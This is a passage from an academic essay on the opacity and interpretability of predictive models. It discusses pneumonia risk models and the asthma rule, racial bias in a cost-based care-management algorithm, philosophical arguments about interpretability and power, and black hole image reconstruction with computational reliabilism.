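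Somebody also has to decide how cautious such a model should be. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tried different settings of the rule program on the same records. When they treated a death in the low-risk group and a false alarm as equally bad, the rules classified about 90 percent of the test patients correctly, but they put nearly everybody in the low-risk group, including 422 people who had died. When they treated a death in that group as 30 times worse, the rules classified only about 45 percent correctly, but just 15 of the 1,521 people in the low-risk group had died. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1 percent in that group, so they would have chosen the model that was wrong more often, a choice anyone can debate without reading the rules.

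### The asthma rule

On one of the project's datasets, the program learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The papers from 1995 and 1997 don't mention this rule. The account comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose lead author had worked on the original study. The paper explains that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the care was good enough to bring their death rate below the average.

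The rule was therefore true of the records. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients with asthma, who tended to survive because they got intensive care.

According to Caruana and colleagues, the neural networks were the project's most accurate models. Because the rule program had found the asthma pattern, the team assumed the networks had too. They knew how to repair that fault, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining. They rejected the networks anyway, because nobody could tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy made pneumonia safer. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

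People could read the rules and not the network because each condition in a rule named something a doctor would recognise, such as a blood pressure or an age. Size alone doesn't explain it, since the rule-based models that Cooper and colleagues tested had 475 conditions on average and their neural network had about 600 weights. Reading a whole rule-based model would still have taken patience, as the smallest had 90 rules and the largest 427.

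### Curves that a doctor can read and redraw

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. Such a model predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one for each variable. Unlike logistic regression, it lets each contribution follow a curve of any shape. Their version also allows contributions from pairs of variables:

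log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds express a probability p as the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). β₀ is the baseline that applies to everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve for one variable, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two variables together, which a computer can display as a coloured map.

The model's baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10 percent. For a patient aged 86 with a temperature above 41.5°C, age adds 0.35 and fever adds about 1. If nothing else contributes, the total is −0.85, and her predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or about 30 percent. If she also has asthma and the asthma curve subtracts 0.5 (a figure invented for this example), her predicted risk drops to 21 percent. A doctor who doesn't believe that asthma lowers her risk can delete the curve, which returns the prediction to 30 percent, or redraw it so that asthma adds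 0.5, which raises the prediction to 41 percent. Deleting a curve doesn't shift the average prediction, because the method centres each curve on zero.

The learning algorithm builds the curves from many small decision trees. After fitting the single variables, it adds pairs of variables that explain some of the remaining error. In the pneumonia model it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model consists of 56 plots. One pair is age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, as expected, but among cancer patients it is highest for the youngest.

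Caruana and colleagues compared this model with random forests and LogitBoost, which combine too many decision trees for people to read. They also tested all the methods on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 variables and about 196,000 patients for training. The table gives each model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

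| Method | Can people read it? | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single variables | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On these two tasks, the readable model lost practically no accuracy. The comparison didn't include a neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, states that the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. These results are from 2015 and come from tables of patient data, so they don't show whether a readable model could do as well on scans.

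### What the reader has to know

The new model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Its readers found two more suspicious curves that the earlier team had not noticed, which lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because such patients get help sooner. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. MediQual, which compiled the database, had coded both normal and missing heart rates as zero.

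A statistician without medical training could read all these plots correctly and find nothing wrong. The asthma curve is surprising only to a reader who knows that asthma makes a lung infection more dangerous. She can explain the curve only if she also knows what happens to asthma patients with pneumonia when they reach a hospital. Without knowing that, she might dismiss the pattern as an error in the data and expect it to disappear with better records. In Facchini and Termine's terms, the model has little access opacity but a good deal of link opacity, because it shows exactly how much asthma lowers the score but not why fewer asthma patients died.

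Intensive care is a plausible explanation for the lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma, but it can't be tested with the model, whose 46 variables don't include admission to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for these admissions either. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, suggests that better care may not be the whole explanation. All the patients in that study were in intensive care, and 22 percent of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34 percent of those without asthma. Extra admissions to intensive care can't explain that gap. The study doesn't refute the usual explanation for pneumonia, because sepsis is a different condition, only 125 of the patients had stable asthma, and these are raw death rates.

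Uncertainty about what kept the asthma patients alive makes little difference to the decision about whom to send home, because all of them were in hospital at the time.

### What happens and what would happen

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, describe the fault as a confusion of two questions. The pneumonia researchers wanted to know how likely a patient was to survive at home, but they trained their models to predict how likely the patient was to survive with the usual hospital care. Death was a suitable target variable, unlike cost in a health programme that used it to stand for need, because death is what doctors want to prevent. But the records showed deaths only under the usual hospital care.

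A model can predict patients' risk of death in hospital correctly and still lead to bad decisions, as these invented numbers show. Suppose that 5 out of 100 asthma patients with pneumonia die in hospital, and that 25 would die if sent home. Of 100 pneumonia patients without asthma, 11 die in hospital and 13 would die if sent home. A model trained on hospital patients correctly predicts a risk of 5 percent for the asthma group and 11 percent for the others. A hospital that uses these predictions to send the lowest-risk patients home would start with the asthma patients, who benefit most from staying.

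Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the numbers that doctors need "predictions under interventions", meaning a patient's risk with a certain treatment and her risk without it. They illustrate the same problem with a model of heart disease based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11 percent. If someone changes the entry to "no medication", the prediction falls to 8 percent. The prediction is higher with medication because doctors prescribe it to people whose blood pressure has been high, and those people are more likely to develop heart disease anyway. The lower figure is therefore no reason for her to stop taking the pills.

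Cooper and colleagues knew about the problem in general terms. In their 1997 paper, they stated their assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They would have preferred data from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but considered such a trial unethical. They could recognise this assumption just by knowing where the data came from and what doctors would use the predictions for. They then learned from the asthma rule that the assumption was probably false for patients with asthma.

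Lasko and colleagues agree that the 2015 study shows the value of readable models, but they criticise its remedy, which is to change the asthma curve by hand. The edited model still doesn't predict how risky it would be to treat a patient at home. The records contain no patients treated at home, so they can't show how much risk the new curve should add. A misleading curve can also look normal. Suppose that heart failure adds 0.3 to the risk score of a patient in hospital but would add 1.5 at home. A doctor who saw the 0.3 increase would probably approve the curve, because she expects heart failure to raise the risk, and hospitals using the model would send some very sick people home.

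Even if the hospital had correct figures for both treatments, it would have to decide whether the savings and comfort of treating patients at home could justify any extra deaths, and if so, how many. Medical knowledge helps a doctor estimate the figures, but it doesn't settle what risk is acceptable.

### Krishnan's argument against interpretability

In a talk about the case, Caruana (2017) imagined a model that was trained on a million patients and reached an AUC of 0.95. He said that a human expert must be able to understand and edit such a model before it is safe to use.

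Maya Krishnan's paper *Against Interpretability* (2020) disputes the general idea that AI systems should be interpretable. Andrea Pederferri's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* gives two reasons. The first is that words like "interpretability" have no clear meaning that engineers could put into practice. The second is that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness, so they should focus on those goals and use whatever tools achieve them.

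Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, supports the complaint about meaning. He found that papers gave different and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretable models, and many notions of what makes a model interpretable. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, blame some of the confusion on people using "explainability" in more than one sense, and offer their own theory of interpretability. The vagueness does little harm to the pneumonia study, because Caruana and colleagues specifically wanted to see what each variable contributed to the prediction and to be able to change that contribution. Krishnan could reasonably answer that they should ask for exactly that and drop the word "interpretability".

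Her point about goals is harder to answer. The goal here is to avoid sending home patients who will die there, and checking the model's performance by subgroup wouldn't show whether it meets that goal. The usual check would compare predicted and actual deaths among the asthma patients in the test set. With the invented numbers above, the model predicts 5 deaths per 100 patients and 5 patients died. It passes because the test patients had received the same hospital care as the patients in the training data. More patients or subgroups wouldn't help as long as all the records came from hospitals.

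Another outside check would have found the pattern. Someone can change "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk falls. This works on a neural network without anyone looking at its weights. Nobody has to suspect asthma beforehand, because a computer can change each of the 46 variables in turn and list the results. A doctor would still have to review the list, using the same medical knowledge she would need to read the curves. Finding the asthma fault therefore did not strictly require examining the inside of the model, but recognising the danger required knowing that the data came from hospital patients and that doctors would use the output to send people home.

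However, people might not have thought to run this check. In Caruana and colleagues' account, the team noticed the problem because they could read the rule. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) makes a similar point about measures of bias, which cover only attributes that people already know about and so can miss unexpected biases. Changing every variable in turn partly solves this problem, but a neural network can also respond to combinations of variables. With 46 variables there are 15,180 possible groups of three, before counting the different values each variable can take. The additive model contains no groups of three, so a doctor who looks at its 56 plots has seen everything it does, though she may still misjudge a plot.

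Cooper and colleagues suggested a more demanding test, which would give a random half of the doctors access to the model and compare how their patients fared. Such a trial could reveal harm from curves that look reasonable. Someone who believes that good testing makes it unnecessary to look inside a model would count this as a serious test. But the trial would detect a fault like the asthma rule only after patients had suffered, and if few patients had asthma, their deaths might barely change the average. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) accepts that people can do without explanations when errors have no serious consequences, or when they have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use. The pneumonia models met neither condition when the team had to decide whether to start a trial.

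### Readable models in medicine after 2015

Some philosophers think medicine should care mainly about accuracy. *“Just” accuracy?* cites Alex London's point that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, and that this need not matter to their practice. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes the argument that less accurate tools lead to avoidable illness and death. The same review also includes the reply that accurate predictions don't automatically make patients healthier. The asthma case supports this reply, because a model that predicted deaths in hospital even more accurately would still have rated the asthma patients as safe.

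Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that interpretability should have priority alongside evidence from testing. They say it may help people find and reduce biases, and that existing legal precedents on negligence don't fit well when a model's recommendation counts as much as a human instruction. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes the more pragmatic view that opacity is a problem to the extent that it keeps a model from working in new settings or keeps doctors and models from making good decisions together. He compares three responses: explaining opaque models after the fact, relying on their accuracy, and building interpretable models from the start.

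The asthma curve would have been wrong even about hospital deaths at a hospital that didn't give asthma patients special care. Lasko and colleagues note that powerful models can pick up many such local practices, including which X-ray machine took a picture or whether a laboratory did a test on a weekend. Using a model can also change these practices. If doctors began sending asthma patients home because of their low scores, the scores would no longer be accurate.

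Readability doesn't solve this problem by itself, and van Geloven and colleagues focus on what a model predicts. They cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on heart-lung machines. All 58 used data only from treated patients, although 11 were mainly meant to help doctors decide whether to start the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state in advance which treatment decision a model should support, and then to estimate the patient's risk under each option. For the pneumonia patients, that would have meant one estimate for care in hospital and another for care at home.

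## A health programme that used cost to stand for need

The pneumonia models predicted the right event, death, but only for patients who were already in hospital. A commercial system that selected American patients for extra care had a simpler fault. It accurately predicted how much patients would cost rather than how much care they needed.

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer people with complex health needs a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used. They do not name its developer, but Becker's Hospital Review (*Common healthcare algorithm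 biased*), citing The Wall Street Journal, identifies the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The system used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year to produce a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

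The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores and found that the Black patients were sicker on average. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia showed the same pattern.

An outsider could discover this only with information about patients' health, not by counting the selected patients by race. Black patients made up about 18 percent of the patients above the 97th percentile, but their share should have been even larger because they were sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2. Someone who saw only the racial shares might have thought the system favoured Black patients, since they accounted for about 12 percent of the yearly records.

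The researchers then simulated a selection without the gap. They replaced a healthier white patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the next two patients in line were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. These figures describe automatic selection, not final enrolment, which also depended on doctors. The simulation also used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no one can know in advance, so a real replacement system would probably raise the share by less.

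### How accurate predictions can fail the programme

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for patients in group W, but only $1,500 for patients in group B, because these patients find it harder to get to a doctor.

1. A system learns to predict next year's spending from this year's records. The records don't mention the group, but they include this year's spending.
2. A patient in group W has three conditions and spent 6,000 dollars. A patient in group B has four conditions and also spent 6,000 dollars. The system predicts 6,000 for both.
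3. Next year both patients spend 6,000 dollars again. The predictions were correct, and a comparison of predicted and actual costs finds no difference between the groups.
4. The programme treats the two patients as equally needy, although one has an extra condition. A patient in group B with three conditions gets a score of only 4,500 and ranks below the patient in group W who is just as ill.

If R is the score and k is the spending per condition, a patient has R/k conditions. At a score of 6,000, a patient in group W has 6,000/2,000 = 3 conditions and a patient in group B has 6,000/1,500 = 4. A more accurate prediction of spending would not close this gap, because the gap comes from the difference in k.

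The real figures follow the same pattern. At the median score, Black patients cost 5,147 dollars in the following year and white patients 4,995. In the top 5 percent, Black patients averaged 35,541 dollars and white patients 34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues note that by this measure one could call the system unbiased. But Black patients cost 1,801 dollars less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

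All these patients had insurance, so lack of cover doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including transport, work, childcare, doctors' attitudes and patients' distrust of the health system. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

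The same predictions could work well for an insurer that has to set aside money for next year's bills, because it needs to know what people will cost. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) accepts such uses but warns that predicted spending alone may be a poor way to find people who would benefit from more care.

Predicting spending made some sense for the care programme, since one of its aims was to save money. But these programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about its budget might therefore have done better to predict avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, instead of total costs.

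### What the researchers could see

Of the five things one might want to see inside a system, the researchers had the target variable, total medical spending in the following year, and the rules for using the scores. They also had much of the data, including each patient's claims and, from separate health records, diagnoses and test results, though the developer had trained the system on national data. For a single computation, they knew the inputs and the resulting score. Their explanation of the bias does not use the steps in between or the learned model's weights.

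Seeing the weights would probably not have helped much. A large weight on last year's spending would look sensible, because past spending is a good predictor of future spending. A reader would worry about it only if they knew that the hospital treats predicted spending as a measure of illness, which they would learn by comparing the target variable with the programme's purpose.

An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in their target variable, and left race out of all of them. The table shows what share of all costs and conditions belonged to the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores, and how many of those patients were Black.

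| Target variable | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but hardly changed the group's share of avoidable costs. The resulting 26.7 percent share of Black patients is a more realistic guide to what a new system could achieve than the simulation's 46.5 percent, because this model had to predict patients' conditions from the previous year's records.

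Human review did little to correct the problem, even though doctors received information from each patient's records along with the prompt to consider enrolment. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the most predicted conditions at each level of the score, the figure would have been 26.9 percent.

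A test against patients' actual health would have caught the fault without any access to the model. But the tests in common use measured how well systems predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries used this measure when it reviewed ten leading systems, including this one. Someone had to compare the target variable with the programme's purpose to see that this was the wrong test.

### What the developer did

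The researchers contacted the developer, who repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than they would have had if both groups had been equally ill.

The two teams then kept the predictors and the training process but replaced the target variable with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. This was an experiment, and the article describes only plans to include improvements in a later version. The researchers continued to work with the developer without pay.

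They concluded that developers can fix this kind of bias by choosing better target variables, without new statistical techniques. But choosing them requires medical knowledge and access to suitable records. Developers must also judge what the programme is for, since patients chosen for having more chronic illness may account for less of the total cost.

### Later work on proxies

Researchers who study measurement call the thing they want to measure, such as intelligence or medical need, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures that construct. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes two ways a proxy can fall short. Sometimes nobody can observe the construct, as with crimes that never come to light, and sometimes people could measure it but practical obstacles prevent them. The care programme is an example of the second,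 because doctors could assess patients' needs in detail if someone paid for it.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, explains that developers who train and test a system on the same proxy may approve a system that predicts the wrong thing. She proposes a statistical test for one aspect of construct validity. The tester names a quantity that the system should not be predicting, such as race, and one or more acceptable proxies for what it should predict. The system passes if its average error is larger for the forbidden quantity than for every acceptable proxy:

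E[error for forbidden quantity] > E[error for proxy j], for every j

Before comparing the errors, the tester calibrates the scores separately for each outcome, so the comparison is fair even if one outcome is much more common. In a university admissions example, the system passed the test for gender but not for race. Failing the test is inconclusive, because the test may miss a real difference.

This test might not have caught the fault in the care programme. It works with yes-or-no outcomes, so the tester would first have to turn illness and spending into categories. More importantly, the average score was at the 50th percentile for white patients and the 52nd for Black patients, so the scores revealed little about race and would probably have passed a test with race as the forbidden quantity. A test with high spending as the forbidden quantity might have detected the fault, but only a tester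 who already suspected the target variable would think to run it. Coston recommends combining her test with checks on other aspects of validity.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating decision-support systems before hospitals use them, tests a system's scores against a separate measure of need. The two should rank patients in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.70, where 1 means an identical order. The measure must not depend on the target variable, must come from outside the model's input data, and must be one that a clinician can defend as a measure of need. *RISED* warns against measures of how much care people use, since these can reflect the same barriers to access that the test is meant to detect.

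The count of chronic conditions in the 2019 study also depends partly on access to care. A patient normally has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so people with poor access may have unrecorded illnesses. If this was more common among Black patients, the real gap was larger than 4.8 to 3.8. The blood tests support the finding, although patients have to reach a clinic for those too.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses the case to test a new measure of how easily a model learns an outcome for each group. In a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, the measure differed by race when the target was cost. Among high-risk patients, the difference disappeared when the target was chronic conditions. A hospital might therefore be able to compare possible targets before training a full system, though someone would still have to propose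 them.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same programme to study the choice of inputs. When the target is bad, leaving out a useful input can improve the selection. Suppose the system in the invented example uses only the number of conditions, without last year's spending. If the groups are equally large at each level of illness, it will predict 1,750 dollars per condition for everyone. Its cost predictions will be too low for group W and too high for group B, but it will rank people exactly by their number of conditions.

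Even a perfect measure of need might not identify the patients whom extra care would help most. Hospitals assumed that the sickest people would benefit most. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a 2026 study of patients in Medicaid (the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes), compared selecting patients by predicted risk with selecting them by predicted benefit. Patients selected by benefit had meaningfully fewer emergency and hospital visits. They tended to be people with new diagnoses, insurance problems or social needs, while more of those selected by risk had several established illnesses. This was a cohort study, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the result. Still, it suggests that need was partly a proxy for the benefit that the programme could bring.

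Cost is still a target for prediction. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) aims to predict costs more accurately and equitably for different groups, especially patients with high needs. More accurate predictions may help with budgets, but the programme's scores already predicted cost accurately for both Black and white patients.

A 2026 article, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, attributes the fault to gaps in people's knowledge. Data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care affects spending. Ethics teams may not have known how to check for this effect, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment. This explanation fits the idea that opacity depends on a person's knowledge, but the article says little about who had the authority to choose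 the target or investigate its effects.

### Kroll's argument about power

A year before the study appeared, Kroll (2018) argued in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. Someone built each system for a purpose and must have had reasons for deciding that it was good enough to use. Others can examine those reasons even if nobody can follow the system's calculations. When outsiders can't examine them, Kroll blames the unequal power between those who control the system and those it affects.

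He describes two ways to understand a system. Intensional understanding concerns its design, including who set the requirements, what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Extensional understanding comes from measuring the system's inputs, outputs and outcomes. He thinks detailed explanations of a system's mechanism receive too much attention, partly because a plausible explanation can make people believe a wrong answer.

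Burrell listed complexity among the causes of opacity. Kroll replies that complexity is also a choice, and that engineers give strong safety guarantees for complex aircraft systems. If a company applies machine learning to data without considering what the result should represent, he would call this malpractice, not an unavoidable mystery.

Much of the care programme case supports him. The most important fact about the system, that it was designed to predict next year's total spending, can be stated in one sentence. Researchers found what was wrong with that design decision from measurements of patients' health, without needing to trace the calculations. Once they had pointed out the bias, the developer confirmed it on its own national data, so it seems that no technical barrier had prevented an earlier check.

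Power also affected who could make such a check. Developers usually keep systems like this one confidential, and Obermeyer and colleagues say that outside researchers often have to guess why a disparity arises. Obermeyer's team could do more than guess because it had the hospital's records and knew the target variable, while a patient with a low score had access to neither.

But the developer controlled the system and still seems to have missed the fault. Nothing in the study suggests that it knew about the bias and hid it. It did not understand how the relation between spending and illness differed by race. Kroll could reply that a careful developer would have looked into this before selling the system. That may be a good reason to hold the developer responsible, but it also means that a developer can control a system without understanding it.

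Kroll's reliance on the builders' reasons has a related weakness. A reviewer who read the design documents would have found a clear reason for using cost, namely that sick people generally need more care and care costs money. The reviewer might well have approved it, since the whole industry used cost in this way. Kroll also calls for real-world testing and recognises that people with different backgrounds foresee different problems. It therefore matters who reviews a system and what they choose to measure.

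The health programme also suits Kroll's argument unusually well, because its fault lay in a goal that people had chosen and could state. In the pneumonia case, the goal looked reasonable, but the models had learned a dangerous pattern. Kroll admits that learned models can be hard to understand mechanically and that methods for testing them from the inside are far from settled. He can be right that no system is wholly inscrutable even if every large system is opaque to somebody for some purpose.

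### Assessing knowledge and values together

If reviewers can approve a bad target for apparently good reasons, it matters who takes part in the review and what they ask. Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans (2024), in *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI*, propose a framework they call "epistemology-cum-ethics". They object that research on transparency usually treats the technical question of how a system works separately from the ethical question of whether its use is right. They want people to state the values involved at every stage, from design and implementation to use and assessment, so everyone with a relevant role can examine those values.

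In *Responsible AI for Research*, Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor propose a framework that starts from Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism. The framework shifts trust from a system's output to the process that produces it, and it opens the assessment to people who are not technical experts. A non-expert usually can't check directly whether a process is reliable, but she can ask whether the developers worked with care and whether their institution had an incentive to get the answer right. The answers are indirect evidence about the system's reliability.

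In announcing a talk on the framework, the Amsterdam Institute for Humanities Research (2022) mentions two sources for these ideas: the study of argumentation, which examines how people can question an expert's authority and trustworthiness, and work on inductive risk, the risk of accepting a wrong conclusion. Mussgnug and colleagues explain that a scientist who calls a substance safe must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. A hospital faces a similar decision when it chooses which patients it would be worst to overlook.

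Durán and Giorgia Pozzi have since taken a related position. According to Mussgnug and colleagues, the two reject the idea that one can settle questions of knowledge about a system before considering ethics. In medical diagnosis, for example, they think a patient's values should influence a system's recommendations or explanations.

Such an assessment of the care programme would have started before anyone trained a model. Nurses and patients could have questioned whether low spending meant good health or poor access to care. When the hospital set the 97th percentile as its threshold, it could have compared the health of the people above and below it. Once the programme was running, doctors could have checked whether patients with low scores were sicker than they appeared. Each of these questions is partly about facts and partly about whom the programme should serve.

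Indirect evidence of reliability could still have misled people here. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the developer as a widely respected leader in data and analytics, so a non-expert who relied on its reputation would probably have trusted the system. Asking about incentives would have been more useful. The patients in the study were covered by contracts that gave the hospital a share of the financial risk of their care, so it had a reason to care about cost as well as need.

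Involving more people would not automatically settle which target to use. Patients might want the programme to target chronic illness, while a hospital might prefer avoidable costs. In the researchers' experiment, targeting chronic illness would have made the selected group 26.7 percent Black, compared with 21.0 percent for avoidable costs, but targeting avoidable costs would have covered more of the avoidable emergency and hospital costs.

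## Black hole images and trusting a method without seeing inside it

Obermeyer's team could check the health programme's scores against patients' blood tests. Astronomers who make a picture of a black hole have no such check, because nobody has a better picture to compare it with. Their mistakes are also unlikely to hurt anyone, so questions of fairness hardly arise. This makes their work a good case for asking whether people can trust a method they don't understand.

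### Many pictures from the same data

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a group of radio telescopes around the world that observe the same object together. Combined, they can make out about as much detail as a single telescope the size of the Earth. In 2019 the EHT collaboration released the first image of a black hole's shadow, in the galaxy M87. In 2022 it released an image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Both images used observations from 2017.

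Each pair of telescopes measures one point of the image's Fourier transform, which is how strongly the source's brightness varies in stripes of one width and direction. A complete set of measurements would determine the picture, but a few telescopes on Earth supply only a small part of that set. Doboszewski and Elder explain in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) that many very different images fit such sparse and noisy data.

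Different images can fit the same measurements, as an invented picture with four pixels shows. The top two pixels have brightness a and b, and the two below them have brightness c and d. One measurement gives the total brightness, a + b + c + d = 10. Another gives the difference between left and right, (a + c) − (b + d) = 2. So a + c = 6 and b + d = 4, but the measurements don't determine how the light divides between top and bottom. The values of a, b, c and d could be 3, 2, 3 and 2, or they could be 6, 4, 0 and 0, with a dark lower half.

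Astronomers need assumptions to choose between such pictures. The EHT's standard algorithms favour images that are smooth and compact and have no negative brightness. In the example, a preference for smoothness selects 3, 2, 3, 2. To check that the assumptions haven't created the result, the collaboration compares images from several algorithms with many settings. For Sagittarius A*, the images fell into four groups. Three of these showed a ring, and the results overall strongly favoured a ring. The bright spots on the ring moved depending on the algorithm, so the collaboration does not trust them.

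### What PRIMO adds

PRIMO (principal-component interferometric modelling) replaces the general assumptions with patterns from simulated black holes. Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* that smoothness may be a poor assumption for black holes, because simulations predict that brightness changes steeply in parts of the image.

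PRIMO's developers started with 30,720 snapshots from simulations of hot, magnetised gas around a black hole. They used a statistical technique called principal components analysis to reduce these to a set of basic images, which can be combined in different amounts to approximate the snapshots. PRIMO then looks for the mixture that best fits the telescope data.

Suppose all the simulated pictures in the four-pixel example are mixtures of two basic images, (3, 3, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0). The right-hand pixels add up to 4 only if the first image has a weight of 1. The left-hand pixels then add up to 6 only if the second also has a weight of 1. The result is 5, 3, 1, 1. The simulations supplied the information about top and bottom that the telescopes could not. But if the true picture were 1, 1, 5, 3, the measurements would be the same, and the method would still produce 5, 3, 1, 1.

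*The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (Medeiros et al., 2023) applied the method to the 2017 data. The new image was about twice as sharp as the original. It contained no negative brightness, although the researchers had not required this. The extra sharpness comes from the simulations, in which fine details are correlated with coarser ones.

PRIMO does not use a neural network, and Doboszewski and Elder trace its opacity mainly to the simulations. They also discuss two methods that do use neural networks, R2D2 and α-DPI. R2D2 passes an image through a series of networks, each of which corrects the previous result. People can look at the intermediate images but can't follow what any one network does. In α-DPI, a network generates possible values for features such as the diameter of the bright ring, and a second step checks them against the telescope data.

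The main attraction of these two methods is speed. The EHT observes for about a week a year and already can't keep up with its data. It published an image from its 2018 observations in 2024 and one from 2021 in 2025. Under a planned expansion, it would observe for about three months a year at first, and later all year.

### Computational reliabilism

If astronomers use a neural network to save time, they can't also follow each of its steps. According to Durán and Formanek, they don't need to. Their computational reliabilism adapts an idea of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. The version for computers is:

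If S's belief in p results from m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p is justified.

A reliable simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. A reader who can't follow its steps can still be justified in believing a claim about the results, for example that they are accurate enough for their intended use. Durán and Formanek argue that if justification required surveying every step, nobody could justifiably believe the results of a large simulation.

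They list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers check whether models with different structures give the same result.
- A history of successes and failures with the techniques involved.
- Expert knowledge, which guides the choice of assumptions and the range of results that scientists find acceptable.

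Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. But they accept that climate scientists have to rely more on expertise because there is too little data for thorough validation.

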